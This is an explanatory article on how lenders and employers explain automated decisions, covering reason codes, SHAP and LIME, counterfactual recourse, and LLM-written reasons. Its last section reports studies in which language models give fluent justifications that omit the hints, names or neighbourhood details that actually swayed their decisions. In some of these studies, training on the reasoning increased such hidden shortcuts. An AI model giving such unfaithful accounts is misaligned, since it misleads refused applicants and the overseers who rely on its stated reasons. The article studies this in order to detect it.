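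This would recover the weights in Maria's original formula almost exactly. With the 40-point penalty added, the result depends on how far the invented applicants differ from her. If they all have between 3.5 and 4.5 years of history and between two and four inquiries, they all get the penalty, so it has no effect on the slopes and doesn't appear in the explanation. If some have eight years of history, those applicants avoid the penalty, which makes history look more important in the fitted line. Someone has to choose how wide this neighbourhood should be, and no width is obviously correct.

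LIME also invents its applicants at random, so running it twice can give the same person two different explanations. Using more invented applicants reduces this problem, but not the uncertainty about the width. Versions of SHAP that use random samples can be unstable for the same reason.

LIME is a poor fit for reason codes even when it is stable. Its coefficients describe how the score would respond to small changes in Maria's features, whereas a reason code should identify what separated her from people the lender approves. Nair and colleagues note that LIME won't work for this purpose if the refused applicant and the baseline are far apart and the model is far from linear between them.

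### Why the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists interviewed said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The paper then compares six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than on criminal justice records with seven features, and they disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression.

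Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations settled down or used far more than the methods' developers recommended. They suggest that complicated models are simply harder to explain correctly. That may be part of it, but methods can disagree even about Maria's original formula, where nothing is hidden:

| Method | Ranking of Maria's features |
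|---|---|
| Size of each weight | Inquiries (10), history (5), debt (2), income (1) |
| Weight × Maria's value | Debt (80), income (50), inquiries (30), history (20) |
| Shapley values against the average applicant | History (30), debt (24), inquiries (20), income (10) |

Krishna and colleagues tested versions of all three approaches. Each calculation here is exact, but each ranks a different feature first because it measures something different. The size of a weight even depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, income's weight would fall from 1 to 0.001 without changing anyone's score. When two methods disagree, both may be right about the model, and the disagreement may mean that nobody has specified what "most important" should mean.

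Data scientists don't seem to have a good way of resolving this. In 86% of responses to a separate online survey by Krishna and colleagues, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as sticking to a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Shanklin and colleagues show that tests for choosing the explanation most faithful to the model can also contradict each other. One common test keeps the features named in the explanation, removes the rest, and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes the named features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a lender deducts the same number of points for a recent default, a recent bankruptcy, or both. An applicant has both, but the notice mentions only the default. Keeping only the default preserves the penalty, so the notice passes the first test. Removing only the default also preserves the penalty, because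 of the bankruptcy, so the notice fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would make a lender's work easier, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. For example, two methods that share an unsuitable baseline can agree on an unhelpful answer.

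### Tests on credit models

Several years ago, FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology, and researchers at Stanford ran what is still the most thorough public test of these tools on credit models. They asked five companies to identify the four main drivers of refusal for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%. They also ran four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME themselves. Blattner and Spiess (2023) give the updated results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

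Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers used two indirect tests. One looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four named features. If those features really drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the lookalikes too. The other test improved the four features where possible and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For the complex models, the average results were:

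| Drivers chosen by | Lookalikes accepted | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Applicants now approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful shares | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |

SHAP did much better than LIME, which was barely better than choosing features at random. The results also depended on how the tools ranked features. Some SHAP tools ranked them by absolute size, which mixes features that helped the applicant with those that hurt. With the worst of these tools, the model accepted 24% of lookalikes. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size, so LIME's poor results may partly reflect an easily fixed mistake. On a simple logistic regression model, LIME lowered predicted risk more than SHAP did but still did worse on the lookalike test.

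These results support using SHAP to find relevant features, but they don't show that it finds the true reasons. People who are similar on four features tend to be similar on related features too, so a tool can do well on the lookalike test by naming a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. The researchers also couldn't test the final step, in which a lender turns features into reason codes, because the credit bureau had hidden many of the feature names.

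Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files so that they would know the exact risk formula, and therefore the true reasons behind a score. They created five batches of 300,000 records, trained a model made of many decision trees on part of each batch, and set the threshold to refuse the riskiest 20%. They then calculated Shapley values for 400 refused applicants per batch, comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose these people at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant according to the model's trees.

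Switching between these two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, even though both groups consisted of people just above the pass mark. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the random comparison group, changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered far more than the model's errors.

One applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available limit on credit cards and similar accounts:

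| | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of limit used | 53% | 27% |
| People with any account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |

The contributions are in log-odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. The random group used as much of their limits as the applicant, so card borrowing explained none of the gap. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, which made late payments less important and card borrowing the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

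Comparing an applicant with similar people who succeeded shows what sets the applicant apart, but it can rank a serious problem lower because the successful group shares it. In this case, late payments added about twice as much evidence of default as card borrowing did, once the rest of the file was known. A reason code is supposed to explain the score, and the factor that most separates the applicant from a particular group isn't always the strongest sign of risk.

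The same case shows how a reason code can mislead even when the calculation is right. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the comparison with the random group, the age of the file was the second-largest harmful factor. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a newer file means lower risk for people who borrow heavily on their cards. The CFPB lets lenders name a factor without saying in which direction it counted, so a notice could list the reason only as "length of credit history". Almost anyone reading that would assume their history was too short.

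Baselines matter in hiring too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking a decision for bias by changing the candidate's value for any *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected trait such as race. The auditor substitutes a value typical of the most successful group, not the average. The better reason to avoid the average is that it includes the disadvantaged group. If a proxy lowers women's scores by ten points relative to men's and half the candidates are women, comparing a woman with the average candidate reveals only five of those points. The paper instead argues that an average baseline could register bias in a decision that used no protected information. This seems mistaken, because changing a feature that the system ignores has no effect, whatever the new value is.

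### Related features and grouping

Shapley values require the lender to score applications that mix two people's features, and some of these mixtures are impossible. For example, a credit file may contain a card's balance, its limit and the percentage of the limit in use. Replacing only the balance produces a file that nobody could have, and nothing in the model's training ensures that its score for such a file makes sense.

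One alternative is to fill in the missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. This keeps the files realistic, but it can attribute part of a low score to a feature the model doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with one it does. This is a serious defect in a reason code, which has to describe something the lender scored.

Sudjianto and Burakov instead replace balance, limit and percentage used together, as one block. Grouping also keeps an important factor from dropping out of the stated reasons when the model measures it in several ways. Suppose Maria's lender split length of history into three features, the age of her oldest account, the age of her newest account and the average age of her accounts, and she lost ten points on each. If the features were ranked separately, her top two reasons would be debt, at 24 points, and inquiries, at 20. If the three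 history features were grouped, they would total 30 points and rank first.

Blattner and Spiess found that much of the disagreement between the better tools disappeared once they grouped related features. The tools had often picked different measures of the same thing, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 or 90 days late. The lender should calculate a group's share directly, since adding up the shares of its individual features generally gives a different answer, according to Sudjianto and Burakov.

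However, grouping features loses detail. An applicant can't tell from a code for "card borrowing" whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, and Blattner and Spiess ask how much information survives when a lender compresses hundreds or thousands of features into four codes. Grouping also gives the lender some control over which reasons appear, since a reason is more likely to appear when its features are combined than when they are split up.

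### Which uses hold up

Reason codes work best for scorecards and other additive models, because the points lost on each feature can be calculated exactly once the lender has chosen a baseline. Lenders would improve reason codes most by telling applicants what the baseline was.

For complex models, Shapley values can still help an applicant find the parts of a file worth checking if the lender groups related features, counts only those that hurt the applicant, and uses a baseline near the threshold. A lender could also repeat the calculation with several reasonable baselines and prioritize the reasons that recur. Debt is among Maria's top two reasons whether she is compared with the average applicant or the best case, so this approach would direct her to the part of her file that contains a stranger's loan.

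Developers can use attribution more freely, because they don't need a single correct ranking. If LIME or SHAP suggests that a hiring model relies on something odd, such as the format of a CV, they can change the format and see whether the score moves.

Attribution is much weaker as evidence that a system is fair, since a developer can build a biased model whose explanations show no sign of bias. It also rarely gives an applicant enough evidence to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when a LIME explanation conflicts with common sense, the conflict shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, not necessarily about the applicant.

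The points in a reason-code calculation also don't indicate how much an applicant would need to change to be approved. Maria loses 24 points on debt compared with the average applicant, but if she brought her recorded debt ratio down to the average, she would score 484 and the lender would still refuse her.

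## Explanations that say what would have changed the outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how an applicant's information would have had to differ to get the opposite decision. Maria can learn from a reason code that her debt ratio lowered her score. A counterfactual explanation also includes the ratio she needed. If her debt ratio had been 10% and everything else had stayed the same, she would have scored 520 and the lender would have approved her.

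*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that every automated decision, favourable or not, come with a statement of what would have changed it. In the paper's example, a borrower who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Lenders can provide this explanation without publishing the model, and applicants don't need to understand the model to use it.

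### Searching for the nearest change

To train a model, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the finished model fixed and adjust the applicant's features until the output reaches the desired value:

x* = arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for that version, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term grows as f(x′) gets further from y′, and the second grows as x′ gets further from x. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can produce different answers.

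The search for the smallest change that would alter a decision normally follows the slope of the model's output. The output of a model made of decision trees changes only in jumps, so there is no slope to follow. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, by Karimi et al. (2020), instead translates the model and the distance between the original case and an alternative into logical formulas. A solver then finds an alternative at a provably minimal distance.

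Either way, someone has to define distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far applicants typically are from the median. Dividing by it puts dollars, years and percentages on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

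Suppose the deviations among Maria's fellow applicants are $15,000 for income, 12 points for debt ratio, four years for credit history and one inquiry. Each of these changes would have given her the missing 60 points:

| Change to Maria's file | Distance |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio from 40% to 10% | 30/12 = 2.5 |
| Credit history from 4 to 16 years | 12/4 = 3.0 |
| Debt ratio to 20% and inquiries from 3 to 1 | 20/12 + 2/1 = 3.7 |
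| Income from $50,000 to $110,000 | 60/15 = 4.0 |

All four statements are true. The first describes the nearest change, but that ranking depends on the other applicants. If their debt ratios varied half as much, the first distance would double to 5 and a longer history would become the nearest change, even though Maria and the model were the same.

A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical alternatives. If the lender added up the squared raw differences, the nearest alternative for Maria would have minus 1.6 inquiries. Wachter and colleagues found the same problem in a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. Under an unweighted squared distance, one student would have needed a previous grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Their preferred measure changed the students' entrance exam scores instead of their grade averages.

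### Changes a person can make

The nearest change may be useless as advice. Maria can't get a 16-year credit history except by waiting 12 years. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to changes the person could make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

The term a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains the changes open to someone with features x. Age stays fixed, a person can gain a degree but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. For linear models such as Maria's formula, a solver either finds the easiest set of changes that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. The proof is useful because an ordinary search can miss a set that exists. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't extend to more complicated models.

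Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a simple model on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Some versions left certain people with no way to win approval, mainly because one feature recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Other versions predicted almost as well and gave everyone a way to win approval. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults, so that an old one eventually stops counting.

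Someone still has to decide what belongs in A(x), and that decision is easy to get wrong. Another experiment in the same paper used a different dataset and treated every feature except age and number of dependants as changeable. The resulting list of changes for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. Under the model, the late payment would have counted in the applicant's favour, but no lender should recommend it.

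### Side effects of following the advice

Counterfactuals usually change one feature and hold the rest fixed, but real actions often change several at once. Suppose the lender calculates Maria's debt ratio by dividing her yearly debt payments by her income. Given the figures in her file, those payments would be $20,000. If she earned $80,000, her ratio would fall to 25% and her score would be 500 + 80 − 50 + 20 − 30 = 520. She would therefore need only half the raise implied by the counterfactual income of $110,000.

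Side effects can also make advice fail. If Maria got her recorded ratio down to 10% by refinancing her loans over a longer period, the new lender's check would add an inquiry to her file. That would lower her score by ten points to 510, and the lender would refuse her again. Ustun and colleagues suggest telling applicants which other features must not change, or setting the target a little high to leave a margin.

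Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, offer a more thorough solution. They search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest altered file:

minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x after A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the lender's decision, and "x after A" includes the action's indirect effects. To work those out, the lender needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others. Karimi and colleagues prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the intended file only if the features a person changes don't affect any others.

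Wachter and colleagues left causes out on purpose, partly because causal models are hard to build and partly because a person checking a file for mistakes doesn't need one. The second reason is right, since correcting a clerical error doesn't change a borrower's salary. But for advice about the future, even a partial model of a household's finances helps, though nobody has a complete one. Some of the links are simple arithmetic, such as the one between income and a ratio that includes it, and a lender has little excuse for ignoring those.

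### Whether the advice still works later

Following advice takes time, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that advice can stop working when the new model is trained on data from a later period or a different place. It can even stop working when a developer retrains a model on the same data, as one would expect if equally accurate models often disagree about individuals.

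König and colleagues add that advice can stop working when enough people follow it. In their example, a company screens software engineers using two signs of skill, a master's degree and frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could pursue either one. Studying for the degree teaches the applicant something, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with a tool that posts trivial updates every day. If enough people do so, the next model will give GitHub activity no weight, and those who followed the advice this way will have gained nothing.

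A recommended action may change a cause of the outcome or only a sign of it. König and colleagues compared three methods by simulating what happened after the model was retrained, using several artificial populations and one based on college admissions data. Ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal method aim to change the model's prediction, while the third method recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified. In the admissions simulation, acceptance among people who had followed the first two kinds of advice fell by nearly 80%. With the third method, it didn't fall in any of the simulations.

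The size of that drop is weak evidence about real lenders, because the researchers deliberately made the signs easier to change than the causes. They also show that advice to improve can, in theory, fail. In one example they constructed, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts everyone with a degree. The applicants it rejects have no degree and tend to be less able to work independently. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified, which lowers the share of degree holders who are qualified. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with a degree.

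These results are a good reason to recommend paying off debt over cosmetic changes to a credit file, but they come from theory and simulation. König and colleagues didn't follow real borrowers to see whether those who took a lender's advice were more likely to repay, and neither did Ustun and colleagues or Karimi and colleagues. We don't yet know whether recourse improves repayment in practice or mostly improves scores.

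Wachter and colleagues suggest solving this by contract. The lender could promise to approve anyone who meets the stated terms by a certain date, or to keep using the old model for people who have received advice based on it. This would move the risk that the model changes from the applicant to the lender. It would also give the lender a strong reason not to recommend anything easy to fake.

### Unequal costs

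Some people can need to change much more than others to get approved by the same model. Ustun and colleagues measured the required change as the largest shift in any one feature, in percentiles of the population. They trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. For the typical young adult, the required change was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. In a separate test on German loan data, the required change differed between comparable men and women even though the model didn't use gender.

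Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't necessarily even out how far rejected applicants in different groups are from approval. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactuals across five datasets, most of them about credit. A common correction that gives some training cases more weight often brought the groups' approval rates closer together. Yet the average gap in distance to approval, measured against the disadvantaged group, rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both figures are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so the finding is better evidence that one kind of fairness can improve without the other than that the correction does serious harm.

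The search method mattered more than the type of model. Disadvantaged groups needed larger changes to be approved when the search copied the nearest approved person in the data, but there was almost no gap when the search could invent new combinations of features. A lender could therefore make its advice less equal by changing only the search method. Cavus and Yardimci also recommend a way of resampling the training data near the threshold, but the improvements they report weren't statistically significant.

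Average costs can hide a further inequality. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of one group and 40% of another, and the average refused person in each group faces a cost of 5. By the usual measure this is fair. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, instead count everyone in the group:

cost to group = average cost among refused members × (1 − approval rate)

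The result is 0.5 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, because people in the second group are four times as likely to need recourse.

All these figures depend on using distance as a measure of effort. Raising one's income by $500 a month is much harder for someone in insecure work than for someone with a choice of well-paid jobs, even if the form records the same change. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) adds that the distance to approval changes whenever the lender changes its model, even though the effort a person has already made stays the same. Distances are useful for spotting a large disparity, but equal distances don't show that two people face equal hardship.

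### Who chooses the explanation

Of the 15 combinations of Maria's four features, 14 allow a change big enough to get her approved. The exception is inquiries alone, since removing all three gains only 30 points. A lender could list the easiest option for each combination, as Ustun and colleagues' software can, but with dozens of features the list would be too long for anyone to read. There is also no neutral test for choosing the best option. *RecourseBench* (2026), a project for comparing recourse methods, treats the methods' goals as conflicting, so no single measure is enough to rank them.

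The lender can choose whichever explanation suits it. Maria's lender could tell her only that she would have qualified with an income of $110,000. That is true, but it would give her no reason to check her debts, which include the stranger's loan. A bank might also prefer to recommend opening a savings account, because that brings it business. Huang and Grote call this problem *explanation hacking*, a term from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. They also note that advice can steer people's financial and educational choices in ways that some consider paternalistic.

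Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the deployer should give whichever explanation best helps the person understand the decision. Huang and Grote think this is too limited. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. Experience might better explain the decision, but Kenji most needs to know about the effect of his race. Wachter and colleagues make the related point that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant.

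Deployers could commit to a distance measure and a list of changeable features before they see any applications, and give each applicant several different counterfactuals. That would stop them from tailoring the choice of counterfactuals to each case, though they could still pick a convenient rule at the start. Limited what-if access to the model would also let applicants test alternatives that the deployer left out.

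### Who has to do the work

Recourse asks the refused person to change, which is hard to defend if the lender made the mistake. Barrainkua and colleagues measure this by counting only the people who would have repaid:

burden on group = average cost among good borrowers refused × (1 − share of good borrowers approved)

A group can bear a heavy burden because its members face costly changes, because the model wrongly refuses more of them, or both.

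Huang and Grote summarise the two main arguments for recourse. One is that people can plan their lives only if they can predict how institutions will respond to what they do. The other is that good advice gives people real options if they have the time and means to follow it. Both are convincing reasons to help someone the lender rightly refused, but they don't justify making a creditworthy person spend two years earning an approval they should already have had.

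Lenders can't easily separate these groups, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can reduce wrongful refusals, and Barrainkua and colleagues report a training method that lowered the burden in every group without reducing the model's overall accuracy. Lenders can also print the recorded value beside the required one, as Ustun and colleagues do in their lists, so that Maria could spot the wrong debt figure. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a counterfactual weak grounds for reversing a decision, but in her case it would at least point to stronger evidence.

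### Competing for a fixed number of places

If an employer with 100 places gives 500 rejected candidates accurate advice and they all follow it, there are still only 100 places next year. Each counterfactual was true because it assumed that only one candidate changed.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people compete for two places, and the lower of the two winning scores is 0.51. Both losers follow the advice to raise their scores to about 0.51, then reapply alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher. One of the two reapplicants is therefore rejected again.

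The researchers then simulated many rounds of this, with candidates who could give up, fall short of the advice or wait before reapplying. When the advice aimed at the previous round's threshold, only about 40% of those who followed it in full and reapplied succeeded. A system that learned by trial and error to set higher targets could raise this to about 95%. But fewer candidates managed the harder changes, and fewer still when the advice had to remain sufficient for five rounds instead of one.

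Real hiring is probably less predictable than the simulation, which kept the scoring model fixed and drew newcomers from the same population each time. An employer may not advertise the same job again, or may want different skills if it does. The employer can truthfully tell a candidate what score would have won a place this year, but it shouldn't present that score as a target for the next application.

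## Reasons written by language models

The models described so far turn a fixed list of features into a score. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text, so it can work directly from a CV or a loan file. If the deployer asks for a reason, the model will write one in fluent sentences. But that reason is a second output of the same model, and it may not describe what produced the decision.

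### How language models screen applicants

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports that recruitment software uses LLMs to extract skills and job histories from CVs and to assess candidates against recruiter-approved qualifications. According to a figure cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, most of them through outside products that sort documents, assess applications or score risk. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how many lenders use LLMs to judge applicants.

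A lender can also keep its ordinary credit model and use an LLM only to put the reasons into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests a version of this, in which researchers give an LLM a credit model's feature attributions and ask it to list the most important features. Anyone with the attributions can check the list against them, which isn't possible when the LLM makes the judgement itself.

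Employers can ask an LLM to judge CVs in several ways. Roy and colleagues tested six: a yes/no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a check of each qualification, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four. They generated CVs for 14 jobs, removed required qualifications from some and added preferred ones to others, and ran all 210 versions through four LLMs 20 times each.

The form of the question often changed the result. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but that model still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. A candidate who lost a comparison because of the order could still receive a plausible explanation about gaps in their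 experience.

### Testing whether the reason is the real one

If an LLM gives its decision before its reason, the reason can't have influenced the decision. Many systems therefore have the model write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it decides. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the reasoning can affect the decision. But the CV is also part of the input, so a candidate's name can affect the decision directly, or affect which arguments the model writes down, without appearing in any of them.

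Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much the written reasoning matters by inserting mistakes into it or rewording it, and then checking whether the answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the reasoning, and on others the reasoning made little difference. This shows whether a model uses what it has written, but not whether it has left something out. To find omissions, researchers use a different test:

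1. Run a case through the model and record the decision.
2. Change one thing, such as the applicant's name, and run it again.
3. If the change shifts decisions across many cases, it influences the model.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions along with a nudge towards a particular answer, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the nudge.

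Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When one of six kinds of hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail aren't signs that an explanation is faithful.

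Young ran the same test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A deployer that forwards only the final answer may therefore pass on the less complete account. All these rates are rough, since Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

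Training can make omissions more common. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental run that penalised the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a reasonable use of "faithful", because an incomplete account can still be accurate about what it includes. But if a rejected applicant's name changed the decision, an accurate paragraph about their work experience leaves out the one fact that would justify a challenge.

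### Experiments on hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models CVs from the information technology sector, changing the names to signal race and gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost identically. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

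In one study of language models screening CVs, none of the written reasoning that was checked mentioned race or gender. The closest check was of Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, on 63 CVs for which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and it also found no mention of either. Asking for reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. It did so for three leading models when the prompt described the company, but the bias returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

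Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which traits to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. One LLM looks at sample applications, proposes factors that might matter, and rewrites each application to strengthen or weaken a factor. The model under test then judges both versions. The researchers report a factor as unmentioned if it shifts decisions but the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

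The tests covered seven models. In hiring, most of the effects that the models' reasoning didn't mention were between 3 and 5 percentage points, again in favour of women and candidates with Black-sounding names. In lending, some models favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one of those cases, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An applicant who received the first version would have seen an ordinary, accurate figure and had no reason to suspect that anything else had affected the decision.

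This test for disclosure is lenient, because reasoning that names a factor only to dismiss it still counts as mentioning it. In loan cases, xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. That claim may be false if changing the background changes the decision.

Bias doesn't always benefit the same group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. Every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it played a recruiter or a senior HR expert. The male and female versions also differed in wording, for example describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter,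 but in only one of four acting as the HR expert.

In their recommendations, the models also described women as warmer and used fewer words suggesting drive or leadership for them. Most of that difference came from the words planted in the CVs. A recommendation can therefore closely reflect a candidate's own wording without showing what determined the salary.

### Reasons for refusing a mortgage

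Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the stated reasons change with the applicant's neighbourhood. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small LLMs twice, once with its real neighbourhood details and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The models had to approve or refuse the loan and, if they refused, choose from nine standard reasons.

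Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions more often. The largest gap was in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Even when a model refused both versions, it often gave different reasons:

| Model | Neighbourhoods | Reason | Cited in minority version | Cited in White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
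| Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Black, Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | "Other" | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The second row is the most striking because the model gave this reason to about half the applicants in both versions, even though the files contained no information about credit history. Anyone comparing the reason with the file could detect this error without running the model again.

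Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate overall, so checking only its decisions would have missed the difference in its reasons. Instructing the models to comply with anti-discrimination law made their use of the vague reason "other" more unequal. They cited it significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20 before the instruction.

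These results show what can go wrong, but they probably overstate how often it would happen at a real lender. The files lacked credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and the prompt stated the minority share of the population outright. Agarwal and colleagues also used small models, most of which weren't trained on the prompt format. Most of the models in these hiring and lending studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to products on sale in late 2026.

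### When the same file gets different answers

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one partly at random. A deployer can set the software to take the most likely word every time, but the answers may still vary slightly. Roy and colleagues used that setting and ran every CV 20 times to allow for the remaining variation.

An LLM's judgments often vary only slightly when repeated. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), repeated scores changed by less than a point on average. But when the models scored only AI-written cover letters, the average gap between strong and moderate candidates was 1.89 points, so a small change could still affect who gets through. Outside hiring, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one LLM gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items. Another model changed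 its verdict only on items close to the cut-off.

Rankings are especially sensitive because a slight change in one candidate's score can move another candidate off the shortlist. To measure shortlist stability, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore runs the same CVs seven times and counts how many of the five with the best average scores miss the top five in each run. Switching models can change the results much more than rerunning the same model. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three LLMs disagreed on the final judgement for 39% of CVs, another example of predictive multiplicity.

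Suppose an LLM would shortlist a candidate, Sam, in 40% of runs. The employer runs it once, and it rejects Sam with a paragraph about limited database experience. In another run, it might have shortlisted Sam and described the same experience as a strength. Neither paragraph can fully explain its decision, because each decision depended partly on chance. A full explanation would have to cover both why Sam had a 40% chance of being shortlisted and the fact that this run happened to produce a rejection.

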